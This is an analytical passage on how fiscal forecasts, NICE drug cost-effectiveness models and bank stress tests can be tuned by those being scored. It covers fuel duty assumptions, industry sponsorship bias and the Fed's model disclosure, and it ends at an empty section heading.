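Fuel duty, a tax on each litre of petrol and diesel, is the clearest case of a score that relies on something unlikely to happen. The government's stated policy is to raise the duty every year in line with the retail prices index, a measure of inflation, but no government has done so since 2011. In March 2022 the government also introduced a temporary cut of 5p a litre, and ministers have now postponed its end five times.

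The OBR has to assume that the planned rises in fuel duty will take place, because by law its forecasts reflect current government policy. Congress's scorekeepers likewise had to assume that Medicare's scheduled cuts to doctors' pay would happen. In March 2025 the assumed fuel duty rises were worth £4.6 billion in 2029–30, nearly half of the £9.9 billion headroom. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October 2026 budget, gives headroom of £14.5 billion, or £10.2 billion if fuel duty stays frozen.

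In that budget, the government postponed the rise to July 2027, when fuel duty is due to go up from 52.95p to 60.59p a litre. The OBR puts the cost of the latest delays at £0.6 billion in 2026–27 and £0.8 billion in 2027–28. It lists no cost for 2029–30, by which time the forecast assumes that the rise has taken place. A Chancellor can therefore give drivers another year's relief without losing headroom, as long as the new date falls before the target year. The cumulative cost of the freezes and the 5p cut, compared with stated policy, has reached £139 billion.

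Ministers have put off the rise because the tax is unpopular and energy prices jumped in both 2022 and 2026. These reasons don't explain why the stated policy is still to raise the duty every year. Announcing a permanent freeze would cost a Chancellor £4.3 billion of headroom at once and give drivers little more than repeated postponements already do. This is a strong incentive to keep the annual rises as stated policy, although it doesn't prove any particular Chancellor's motive.

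The OBR can't change the assumption, so it publishes the lower figure beside the official one. Readers can therefore correct the official figure in seconds, but the postponements have continued.

### Counting money from inspectors

The OBR also counts the revenue that extra tax inspectors and debt collectors will probably recover, whereas the American rule gives no credit for revenue from tax enforcement. It first reduces the estimate to allow for staff problems, optimism and taxpayers' efforts to adapt, and it asks the Treasury to confirm that it will fund the staff.

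Governments have used this heavily. Since the start of 2024 they have announced about 65 compliance and debt measures, which the OBR expects to reduce unpaid tax by around £8 billion in 2029–30, more than half of the latest headroom. The share of tax that goes unpaid has been roughly flat in recent years, so the forecast depends on a clear break from that trend. Such breaks have happened before, most notably in the early 2010s, and the OBR says the reduction could be larger or smaller than forecast.

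In a smaller example, the October 2026 forecast included savings from 900 additional staff who would review benefit claims. After the OBR had closed its pre-measures forecast, it learnt that the government would not fund these staff beyond 2028–29, the year before the target year. The OBR will review the savings at its next forecast. The OBR doesn't suggest that anyone withheld the information on purpose.

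### Arguments over adjusting policy to the forecast

The simplest defence of the Treasury is that a fiscal rule is supposed to change policy. If a forecast shows that the government will miss its target, ministers should raise taxes or cut spending until the forecast shows the target being met. A Chancellor who ignored the forecast would be much easier to criticize. Reeves defended responding to the forecast as a way to give "confidence that we'll continue to provide economic stability".

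The record partly supports this defence. The OBR's borrowing forecast got worse on 15 occasions between June 2010 and March 2025, and governments fully offset the change on only five of them. When the forecast improved, governments almost always spent at least part of the gain. This asymmetry raises borrowing even if forecast errors are random. Suppose the forecast improves by £10 billion, the government spends half of that, and the forecast then worsens by £10 billion with no response. Borrowing ends up £5 billion higher, although the two forecast changes cancel out. Reeves did better on this count than most Chancellors because she restored the whole margin.

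The objection is that such precise adjustments respond mostly to noise. Even after the £14.0 billion of measures, the OBR put the chance of meeting the rule at 54 per cent, and without them it would presumably have been a little under half. Hughes told the MPs that recent Chancellors had left so little headroom that "very small changes in the fiscal outlook" could force a response. He added that it was up to Chancellors to choose the rules, the policies and the headroom. According to a second City AM report on the statement, IFS economists complained that Reeves had left "the same £9.9 billion sliver of headroom" and that this created more uncertainty.

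These positions are compatible, because the defence justifies responding to a forecast that misses the target but not designing a package in a few weeks around one year's figure. A larger margin would let a Chancellor ignore most revisions, but it requires higher taxes or lower spending, and a later Chancellor may be tempted to use it. In April 2026 a House of Lords committee called for much larger buffers that governments would not treat as a "piggy bank", according to IFA Magazine's *Governments must stop using fiscal ‘headroom’ as a piggy bank they can*.

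### Larger headroom and fewer tests

Reeves more than doubled the headroom to £21.7 billion in the budget of November 2025. The OBR was worried by leaks and misleading briefings about its forecasts in the run-up to that budget, so it published the results of its pre-measures rounds. An MP quoted by Parallel Parliament (2025) called this step unprecedented. It let outsiders see which figures the Treasury had when it made its decisions.

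Much of the additional headroom has since gone. By March 2026 a better forecast had added £8 billion and new policies had used up £6 billion. Headroom then fell by another £11 billion, mostly because of higher interest rates and inflation, and the October 2026 budget put back £2 billion. This left £14.5 billion, about half the average since 2010. The OBR puts the chance of meeting the rule at 56 per cent; a 70 per cent chance would require about £50 billion of headroom. The Chancellor who took over in the summer of 2026 made no attempt to restore the previous figure, so the Treasury does not always match it exactly the way it did in March 2025.

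The OBR still makes two forecasts a year but now has to test the government against its fiscal rules only once, and it made no formal assessment in March 2026. This removes the official verdict that prompted the previous spring's hurried measures, but the information behind it is still available. The OBR's later figures imply that headroom in March 2026 was about £24 billion. If it had been negative, journalists and investors could have worked that out, and the Chancellor might have felt much the same pressure to act.

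The Treasury has also asked to see the forecast fewer times. Before the October 2026 budget it received one pre-measures forecast, on 18 September, and had until 20 October to make its final decisions. A single forecast could reduce the temptation to react to every small revision. It also gives officials a fixed shortfall and a month to fill it, which might make precise adjustment easier.

A more promising change makes the third year of the forecast the target year, instead of the fourth or fifth. From the next spending review, departments must have detailed budgets for that year, so a Chancellor will find it harder to gain headroom from unspecified cuts. But the target year will now move forward each year with the forecast. The Lords committee, whose report Wired-Gov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) summarizes, warned that a government can meet the similar rule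 on debt through "promises of policy action which are never fulfilled". Ministers can do the same with fuel duty. As long as they keep postponing the planned rise to a new date before the target year, it can keep adding to headroom without ever taking place.

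## Drug prices and cost-effectiveness models

When England's National Health Service (NHS) considers paying for a new medicine, the manufacturer builds the whole model of the medicine's costs and benefits and submits it to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body. Independent academics check the model, and a NICE committee then compares the result with a published threshold. The proposer has a smaller role in British tax and benefit changes, where the Treasury supplies the first estimate of what a change will raise or cost but the OBR makes the forecast.

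### The cost of a QALY

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long patients live with how good their health is. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and so do two years in a state of health that people value at half of full health. The score is the extra cost of the new drug for each QALY it adds:

cost per QALY gained = (C_new − C_old) / (Q_new − Q_old).

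C is the average cost of treating a patient, including the drug and other care, and Q is the average number of QALYs a patient gets. "Old" refers to the comparator, the treatment patients would otherwise receive. Health economists call the result the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. For a drug that adds both costs and QALYs, a lower ratio is better.

Clinical trials often end while many patients are still alive, so the company has to make assumptions about what happens to them afterwards. A typical cancer model divides patients among three states, usually stable disease, worsening disease and death. The company fits curves to the trial data to predict how many patients will be in each state years later. Two curves can fit the data about equally well but give very different predictions for the years after the trial.

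Suppose a new drug adds £24,000 to the cost of treating each patient. Patients gain 0.5 QALYs if the benefit stops when the trial ends, and 0.85 if it continues. The last row of the table shows how far the company would have to cut the price to get the same score without assuming that the benefit continues.

| Version | Extra cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit stops with the trial | £24,000 | 0.50 | £48,000 |
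| Benefit continues after the trial | £24,000 | 0.85 | about £28,200 |
| Benefit stops with the trial, lower price | about £14,100 | 0.50 | about £28,200 |

The assumption is therefore worth nearly £9,900 per patient to the company. It may be true, but the trial ended too early to show whether it is.

NICE limits the company's freedom with a "reference case", a list of methods that every submission must use for at least one set of results. Companies can add other analyses if they justify them and keep them separate. The list includes how to value quality of life, and changing the list can alter many scores at once. NICE recently adopted a new method for this, and Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns on behalf of the drug industry that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve patients' lives without extending them.

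### The threshold and its exceptions

NICE's standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for more than two decades, and has been £25,000 to £35,000 since April 2026. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), committees using the old range were normally meant to approve a drug below the lower figure and reject one above the higher figure. For drugs in between, they also considered how uncertain the estimate was and how innovative the drug was. The example drug would have a reasonable chance of approval at £28,200 and very little at £48,000.

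The government, not NICE, chose the new level, partly to support the life sciences industry. NICE could not apply it without a direction from the Health Secretary, and said decisions on overall spending were a matter for elected ministers. The announcement came at about the same time as a drug tariff deal with the United States, according to pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point*.

NICE was already recommending 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluated, and expected the change to add three to five medicines or new uses a year. The industry's trade body, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), made an early estimate that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Neither figure measures how much of the increase will go into higher prices for drugs that would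 have passed anyway. For a drug that adds 0.5 QALYs, the most a company can charge above the cost of existing treatment has risen from £15,000 to £17,500 at the top of the range.

NICE makes exceptions to its usual threshold. For treatments of very rare diseases, it can use a range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. For severe conditions, it multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7. The higher weight would raise the example drug's 0.5 QALYs to 0.85, the same increase that the assumption of lasting benefit produces.

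Committees also use their discretion to apply both stricter and looser limits. ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) cites research that put the average threshold committees applied in 2022–2024 at £24,427, near the middle of the old range. Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus (2017), however, found in *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* that 72 of 100 appraisals from 2009 to 2014 ended in a recommendation. In 43 of those, the committee's preferred figure was £30,000 or less, but the other 29 drugs were recommended with a higher figure or with none stated. A company aiming just inside the limit therefore has to guess where the limit will be.

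### Who pays for the study

The largest body of evidence on bias comes from cost-effectiveness studies in medical journals, not from submissions to NICE. *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (Bell, Urbach and colleagues, 2006) collected 494 studies published up to 2001, which reported 1,433 ratios. The median ratio was $13,083 per QALY in studies with industry funding and $27,400 in studies with other funding. After adjusting for other features of the studies, Bell and colleagues found that the odds of a favorable ratio, meaning one below the common American benchmark of $50,000, were 3.2 times as high with industry funding. The odds are the chance of getting such a ratio divided by the chance of not getting one.

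In *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, Xie and Zhou (2022) did a similar analysis of 8,192 studies published up to 2021. The two samples overlap because both come from the same registry, but most of the studies in the larger one appeared after 2010. Industry at least partly funded 2,437 of the 8,192 studies. Of these, 78.1 per cent reported a result below $50,000 per QALY, compared with 65.4 per cent of the rest. Among treatments more effective and more expensive than the alternative, cost-effectiveness ratios were 33 per cent lower in industry-funded studies than in the others, after adjustment for disease and study design.

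The difference was clear in studies that relied on models, but not statistically significant in those that used patient data collected alongside a single trial. This fits the idea that sponsors benefit from having more assumptions to choose, although there may still be a difference in the trial-based studies. The difference was also significant among studies that scored above 3 on the registry's 0-to-7 scale for the quality of methods and reporting.

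It is less clear that anyone aimed at a particular threshold. Bell and colleagues noticed that few ratios lay between $50,000 and $100,000, and suggested that, if bias was the reason, the target was somewhere between $20,000 and $50,000. But their counts fall steadily as the ratios rise. Leaving out treatments that saved money, there were on average about 290 ratios per $10,000 interval below $20,000, about 87 between $20,000 and $50,000, and 31 between $50,000 and $100,000. A distribution with a long upper tail would look much the same without any threshold, and ranges this wide would hide a spike just below $50,000.

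Xie and Zhou's results also look more like a general shift towards lower ratios, together with a shortage of very bad results, than an effort to hit a single target. Industry funding multiplied the odds of a favorable result by 2.06 at a threshold of $50,000, 2.95 at $100,000 and 3.34 at $150,000. If sponsors had mainly been nudging results from just above $50,000 to just below it, the effect should have been greatest at $50,000.

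### Do companies simply study better drugs?

Bad results could be scarce in published studies even if nobody adjusted a model. Companies may abandon drugs that look like poor value before selling them, and pay for studies mainly of drugs they expect to do well. Less innocently, sponsors may leave unwelcome results unpublished. Either kind of selection would make the published results look better than a random sample.

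Companies choose which drugs to submit to NICE. The conference abstract *Have NICE's Increased Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Improved Technology Appraisal Outcomes?* reports that 24.2 per cent of appraisals in 2025 ended because the company did not submit evidence. The share was 19.2 per cent after the higher threshold took effect, though that figure covers only a few months. NICE's 91 per cent approval rate must exclude these appraisals, so it partly reflects companies' decisions about which drugs were worth submitting.

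However, selection cannot explain why two teams disagree about the same drug. In its early years, NICE commissioned a university group to make its own estimate alongside the company's. *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness* (Miners, Garau and Fidan, 2005) compared the two estimates in 27 appraisals. The company's cost per QALY was lower in 21, the same in two and higher in four. If each side had been equally likely to produce the lower figure, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand.

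In Japan, the authorities rather than the companies choose which drugs to evaluate, mostly on expected sales, and use the results to adjust prices. Hirano, Yuasa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Differences Between Manufacturers and Public Analyses in Health Technology Assessment*, examined evaluations of 31 drugs covering 74 groups of patients. The companies' analyses put 71.6 per cent of the groups in the most favorable price band, compared with 43.2 per cent in the public analyses. Some of the researchers work for Pfizer and the consultancy IQVIA, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap. The researchers link the gap largely to different assumptions about quality of life and patients' starting condition, and want clearer official guidance.

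Studies of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, also cast doubt on the theory that company-sponsored studies get favorable results just because companies study better drugs. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention* reports that every company-sponsored study it reviewed found the sponsor's statin good value against whatever it was compared with, including rival statins. Rival products cannot all be better value than one another for the same patients at the same prices, but each company may have chosen the comparison or the patients that suited its product.

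### Lower prices

A company can also improve its score by charging less, which is a real gain to the NHS. If the example drug's extra cost falls from £24,000 to £14,100, the improvement in its score comes entirely from the lower cost, not from tuning.

Such cuts can change decisions. In 23 of the appraisals that Carroll and colleagues studied, the company offered a discount after the committee had published its draft decision, and the recommendation improved in 15 of them. Discounts remain common. *Examining NICE Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Across Oncology and Non-Oncology Appraisals* (2026) counts 22 recent appraisals with a patient access scheme (the usual form of discount), 10 with another commercial agreement and two with both.

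In September 2026 NICE declined to recommend lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents nearly all HIV infections. Collins (2026), in *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*, attributes the decision mainly to the price, which put the drug's cost above roughly £30,000 per QALY in NICE's modelling.

Bunching would be weaker evidence of tuning here than in the budget cases, because companies can set their prices to meet the threshold. A company with a patent has good reason to charge as much as the threshold allows, so many drugs should fall just inside it even if every model is accurate. Outsiders would also struggle to measure the bunching, since discounts are often confidential and NICE often removes key figures from its published reports.

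Optimistic assumptions are still harmful when a company cuts its price, because they reduce the size of the cut it needs to make. At £35,000 per QALY, every extra 0.1 QALYs that the committee accepts lets the company charge £3,500 more per patient. If the committee accepts 0.85 QALYs for the example drug, the company can charge up to £29,750 more than existing treatment costs. If the true gain is 0.5 QALYs, the NHS pays £59,500 per QALY, although the official score is exactly £35,000.

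### Where the estimates differ

*Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions* (Chauhan, Miners and Fischer, 2007) compared companies' estimates with those of university groups in 32 appraisals, treating costs and benefits separately. The company's estimate of the new drug's cost was higher than the academics' in only nine of the 32. Its estimate of the old treatment's benefit was higher in only seven of the 29 appraisals with usable figures. The paper found no clear difference in the estimates of the new drug's benefit or the old treatment's cost.

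Understating the old treatment's benefit is less obvious than exaggerating the new drug's, but it works just as well. If patients get 3 QALYs on the new drug and 2.5 on the old one, the gain is 0.5. Lowering the old treatment's figure to 2.15 raises the gain to 0.85 without changing any claim about the new drug.

Chauhan and colleagues hoped to trace the gap to particular inputs, such as drug prices or the risk of a disease getting worse, but gave up because the two models in each appraisal usually had very different structures. They did compare how many years the models covered and found no significant difference.

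### What independent reviewers change

In 2005 NICE introduced a faster procedure, now the usual one, in which only the company submits a full model. An academic group looks for faults in the model and reruns it with other assumptions. This costs less than building a second model, but the group starts from a structure that the company chose.

Carroll and colleagues examined 100 appraisals. In 93 of them, the reviewers' report contained new estimates, with a median of seven per report. Reviewers corrected definite errors in 35 per cent of reports and departures from NICE's rules or good practice in 18 per cent. In 89 per cent, they tested matters of judgment, where the company's assumption was defensible but so was another.

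The judgments could matter far more than the errors. For the cancer drug pemetrexed, correcting an arithmetic mistake raised the cost per QALY from £33,732 to £33,817. All the reviewers' changes together raised it to £47,239, so checking only for errors would have missed nearly all of the increase.

Reviewers' figures are not final either. The maker of rivaroxaban, a drug used to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, submitted an estimate of £18,883 per QALY compared with the older drug warfarin. The reviewers ran 21 alternative analyses, and the committee at first accepted that the figure could be as high as £62,568. After more work by the company, the committee settled on a range of £2,870 to £29,500 and judged the drug good value. The top of that range was just inside the £30,000 limit, but one case is not enough to tell whether anyone was aiming for it.

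More recent figures for cancer drugs suggest that review substantially raises the estimated cost per QALY on average. In *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations* (2022), Ball, Levine and colleagues compared 36 uses of cancer drugs that agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia had all assessed. At NICE, the average cost per QALY rose from $66,000 in the companies' submissions to $113,000 after review, and the average gain fell from 1.17 QALYs to 0.68. In Canada, the average cost per QALY rose from $110,000 to $201,000. The averages are rough because the published reports often left out the numbers, but the fall in QALYs would by itself account for most of the rise at NICE. NICE's reviewers criticized how companies projected survival beyond the trial in 69 per cent of cases.

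A larger Canadian sample shows a similar pattern. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* covers 73 uses of cancer drugs. Reviewers gave a low and a high estimate of the cost-effectiveness ratio for each use. On average, the low estimate was 1.24 times the company's figure and the high estimate was 2.7 times that figure. Only 19 of the companies' figures fell within the reviewers' range.

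Committees tend to side with the reviewers. Companies told ABPI where the final figure fell in 78 recent NICE appraisals, and in 46 of them it was closer to the reviewers' estimate. ABPI thinks committees have become too cautious. In a fifth of appraisals, companies complained that the committee had counted uncertainty twice, first by choosing pessimistic assumptions and then by applying a stricter threshold. These figures come from the companies themselves and cover about half of all appraisals, but the complaint is reasonable in principle. If committees expect every submission to be optimistic and mark it down, a company that submits a fair estimate will do worse than it deserves and will have a reason to submit a more optimistic one next time.

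The size of the correction therefore doesn't measure the size of the bias. Reviewers may overcorrect, and none of these comparisons checks either side's figure against how long patients went on to live. The gap runs in the same direction across three countries and several kinds of disease, which is evidence that companies choose favorable assumptions. Its size is much weaker evidence of how much they gain.

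In 2017 NICE introduced a lighter and faster review for drugs whose makers submitted an estimated cost below £10,000 per QALY. Until NICE dropped the scheme, companies had a second threshold to aim for, and meeting it brought less scrutiny. Carroll, Houten and colleagues (2017), in *What is the evidence from past National Institute of Health and Care Excellence...*, looked at 171 earlier appraisals and found 26 that would have met the basic condition. Nineteen of the drugs passed at the first attempt. The committee held back the other seven, and after further work it restricted the use of three and recommended four in full, mostly at estimated costs between £10,000 and £30,000 per QALY.

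One of the restricted drugs was aripiprazole, for teenagers with schizophrenia. Its maker had put the cost at £6,200 per QALY compared with olanzapine. The committee thought risperidone was the proper comparator, and against that drug the figure was above £30,000. Under NICE's original proposal, only drugs with strong evidence would qualify for the faster route, and outsiders would help to check each submission first. This might have exposed the problem, which reviewers would have missed if they had accepted the £6,200 figure without questioning the comparator.

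## Bank stress tests, secret and published

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, and regulators use the result to set the bank's minimum capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, so it absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders do. Banks generally want to hold less capital than regulators want them to, because they could lend against or pay out anything above the requirement.

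In drug appraisals the company builds the model, but in the main American bank stress test the regulator builds it and the bank supplies only data. The bank can still improve its result by changing what it owns, and it can do this more precisely if it knows the regulator's equations. The stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was public from the start, whereas the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, disclosed only parts of its models for large banks until October 2025.

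### How the test sets a capital requirement

Regulators measure capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the main weights as 0 per cent for US government bonds, 50 per cent for most mortgages and 100 per cent for most corporate loans.

The Fed first writes a scenario for a severe recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaked at 10 per cent, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed then feeds the scenario and each bank's data into 21 component models, which its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes. Some predict losses on loans or trading, and others predict income and expenses. Together they project the bank's capital ratio over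 nine quarters. The Fed assumes the bank's balance sheet stays the same throughout, so a bank can't do well in the test by planning to stop lending.

Since 2020 the result has fed directly into a requirement called the stress capital buffer, which a bank must hold on top of a fixed minimum:

buffer = the larger of 2.5 per cent and (projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends).

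Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets. In the test its capital ratio falls from 12 to 9 per cent, and its planned dividends come to 0.5 per cent. Its buffer is 3.5 per cent, or $35 billion. The bank can make two types of corporate loan, which have the same risk weight:

| | Loss in the Fed's model | True loss in a severe recession |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6% | 6% |
| Type B | 4% | 9% |

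If the bank moves $100 billion from type A to type B, its projected losses fall by $2 billion and its buffer falls to $33 billion, ignoring taxes and interest, but its true losses in a recession would rise by $3 billion. Type B probably pays more interest, because the borrowers are riskier. A bank that knows only its own estimates can tell that type B is risky, but not that the Fed's model underestimates the risk.

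Bunching would be hard to interpret here. Lower projected losses reduce the requirement until the buffer reaches its 2.5 per cent floor, so any bank with small enough projected losses will be at the floor, whether or not it tried to be.

### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee mortgages from lenders, and by mid-2008 their holdings and guarantees totaled about $5.2 trillion. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base a capital rule on a stress test. The test had to go through public comment and be specific enough for anyone with the data to run it. "The model can't be a black box," OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999.

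OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the rule, which came into force in 2002 with every equation and parameter published. In a paper that Fannie Mae published that year, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard. In all 24 quarters up to June 2008, both companies reported more capital than the test required. The government took control of them in September 2008, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

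Because the model was public, economists could later rebuild it. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen tested its equations for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. They used a large commercial dataset of loans the two companies held or guaranteed. To separate faults in the equations from the effects of an unexpectedly bad economy, they first ran the model with the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred.

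Even with this help, the model performed badly once house prices began to fall. It predicted that about 0.5 per cent of the mortgages would default over two years. The actual figure was about 2 per cent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 per cent in 2008.

OFHEO had estimated the parameters from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated them. In the older data, a borrower who had put down less than 10 per cent of the price was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down more than 40 per cent. In data from 2001 to 2008, the ratio was 16. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the same equations every quarter, using only the previous seven years of data, the forecast errors after 2006 were about half as large. Their third version added credit scores, loan documentation, local unemployment and county house prices.

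They then ran each version through OFHEO's ten-year stress scenario. The table shows projected losses after fee income, as a share of the mortgages. For comparison, the law separately required capital of at least 0.45 per cent against mortgage guarantees.

| Version of the model | Projected loss when the government stepped in | When the loss first exceeded 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| As OFHEO published it | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
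| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.70% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | 3.70% | Near the end of 2007 |

OFHEO therefore got its first warning from the published model in the quarter when the companies failed. With an updated model, it would have had the warning three quarters earlier, which might still have been too late to raise enough capital.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall by 11 per cent from their peak, but they fell by 18 per cent. More questionably, the scenario had prices rising by 2 per cent over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are most likely to default. With the actual path of prices and the best version of the model, Frame and colleagues get a projected loss of 0.67 per cent in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the failure. They criticize OFHEO for the rising prices at the start, but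 not for failing to foresee the size of the crash, since hardly anyone foresaw it.

A third weakness, which any version of the test would have had, was that it covered only loans already on the books. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them.

### Was the model exploited, or only out of date?

Frame and colleagues show that the model became outdated. They write that full disclosure "would have allowed" Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to take risks that the model captured poorly, but they don't test whether the companies did so.

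Some of their results are evidence against deliberate exploitation, at least in ordinary mortgages. The published model left out credit scores and whether borrowers had documented their income. A company exploiting the model could have bought loans that were weak on these two points, and adding the two variables should then have improved the forecasts a good deal. Adding them made no significant difference. Most of the gain from the extra variables came from local unemployment and county house prices. Credit scores on new loans had fallen only modestly, with the 10th percentile dropping from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007.

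The companies also had little to gain from a better score. Between 2003 and 2007 the stress test never required Freddie Mac to hold capital of more than 2 per cent of its assets, while a simpler fixed rule required 3 to 4.5 per cent, so lowering the stress test's figure would not have freed any capital. (The test came closer to constraining Fannie Mae for a time, since Fannie Mae's corrected accounts put its 2003 capital almost exactly at the level the test required.) But a test this lenient also placed no limit on extra risk, so the companies could buy riskier loans without needing to know which ones the model misjudged. The study also leaves out the quarter of the business that was not in 30-year fixed-rate mortgages.

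The reason OFHEO never updated the model is less clear. Frame and colleagues think disclosure was partly responsible, because every material change meant another round of public rulemaking. But OFHEO was also politically weak, and might not have updated the model even if it had been secret. Congress set its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a 2005 budget provision made the agency's funding conditional on its director being replaced.

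### The Federal Reserve's partial disclosure

The Fed's tests grew out of the financial crisis that brought down Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2009 regulators tested 19 large financial companies and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. They published the scenario, an outline of the method and each company's result, and investors' confidence recovered. The Fed then made the tests annual and began using its own models to estimate most of the losses.

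The Fed disclosed its models gradually. Until 2018 banks saw only broad descriptions, according to the Duke University blog post *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 the Fed also published some equations, lists of the most important variables and the losses its models predicted for hypothetical loan portfolios. A bank could use these to learn roughly how the models treated different loans, but not to calculate its own result.

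The schedule also gave some protection against manipulation. The Fed tested each bank's balance sheet as of 31 December and had until 15 February to announce the scenario, so a bank could usually learn the details only after it was too late to adjust.

Even so, banks found ways to do better in the tests. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who was vice chair for supervision from 2022, gives the most specific example in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). He says that in the late 2010s some banks bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. These short-term contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But renewing them in a real downturn would have become prohibitively expensive.

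If Barr is right, this was tuning, because the hedges were real contracts, truthfully reported, that offered little lasting protection. He doesn't name the banks or give data, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect. The example also supports both sides of the argument over secrecy. The banks could tune their results without the full models because they could guess that the next scenario would again be a deep recession. Supervisors were eventually able to stop the practice because they could look at a bank's conduct as well as its score.

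### From the lawsuit to the final rules

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its models. Bank trade associations sued it the same month, arguing that it should not set capital requirements with models and scenarios that the public had never been able to comment on. Barr describes the announcement as a response to the lawsuit the Fed expected. Michelle Bowman, who now holds his former post, largely agrees about the order of events but was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

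GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that the Fed's board voted 6–1 in October 2025 to propose the new rules. The Fed published the models at the same time, with their equations, variables and coefficients, the reasons for each choice and the alternatives it had considered. This went much further than CBO's release of code for some of its models. The release could not be undone, and Barr objected that the Fed should have asked whether to publish the models before doing so.

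The Fed ran its usual test in 2026 but froze banks' buffers at their existing levels until 2027 so it could first use the comments to correct its models. A better score in 2026 therefore did not lower a bank's requirement, which makes that year's results a poor guide to the effects of disclosure. The average projected fall in capital ratios shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, but the Levy Economics Institute attributes this to higher projected revenue, largely from higher long-term interest rates, rather than lower projected losses.

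The board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now ask for comments every year on its scenarios and any material change to its models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's last two test results. The Chinese journalist 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about 50 per cent without materially changing their overall level.

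Simple arithmetic gives the same figure for averaging alone. If d(t) is a bank's result in year t, the averaged requirement changes from one year to the next by

[d(t) + d(t − 1)]/2 − [d(t − 1) + d(t − 2)]/2 = [d(t) − d(t − 2)]/2.

When results vary randomly around a stable level, averaging two years' results typically halves the yearly change in the requirement, which would otherwise be d(t) − d(t − 1). But if risk is rising steadily, the requirement lags behind it. If a bank's projected loss goes from 2 to 4 per cent, its requirement in the first year is based on 3 per cent. Averaging also does little to discourage tuning, because a trick that lowers one year's result by a percentage point lowers the requirement by half a point for two years.

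### Riskier assets and window dressing

Barr was the only dissenter both times. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicts that banks will move into assets whose risk the published models underestimate, as in the example of the two loans. He also expects more window dressing, in which a bank makes its balance sheet look safer on the date of the test and reverses the changes afterward.

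The Fed's case for publication makes the first prediction plausible. One of its stated aims is to help banks assess "how changes in their business activities might impact" their results. Knowing how the model responds to such changes helps a bank plan sensibly, but a bank would need the same knowledge to tune its activities to the model. Barr says that the Fed's proposal acknowledges that gaming will increase but does not try to estimate by how much.

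The rules give some protection against banks tuning their balance sheets to a particular scenario. The proposal moved the date of the tested balance sheet from 31 December to 30 September. If the Fed releases each draft scenario after that date, banks will still have to settle their balance sheets before they see it. Banks with large trading books will also face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, so a hedge against only one of them may not help. These measures do less to prevent tuning to the loan models, which will probably change little from year to year, so a bank can spend several years moving into the loans that the models treat leniently.

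Barr also worries that if all banks manage their business around the Fed's models, they may crowd into assets whose risk those models underestimate, so a single error could hurt many banks at once. He calls this a "model monoculture". When banks rely on their own risk estimates, their mistakes differ, so one bank may avoid an asset whose risk another underestimates. The largest banks must still run stress tests with their own models, which may slow this convergence, though Barr expects them to invest less in that work when a different model sets their capital requirement.

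### What banks have done with their own risk models

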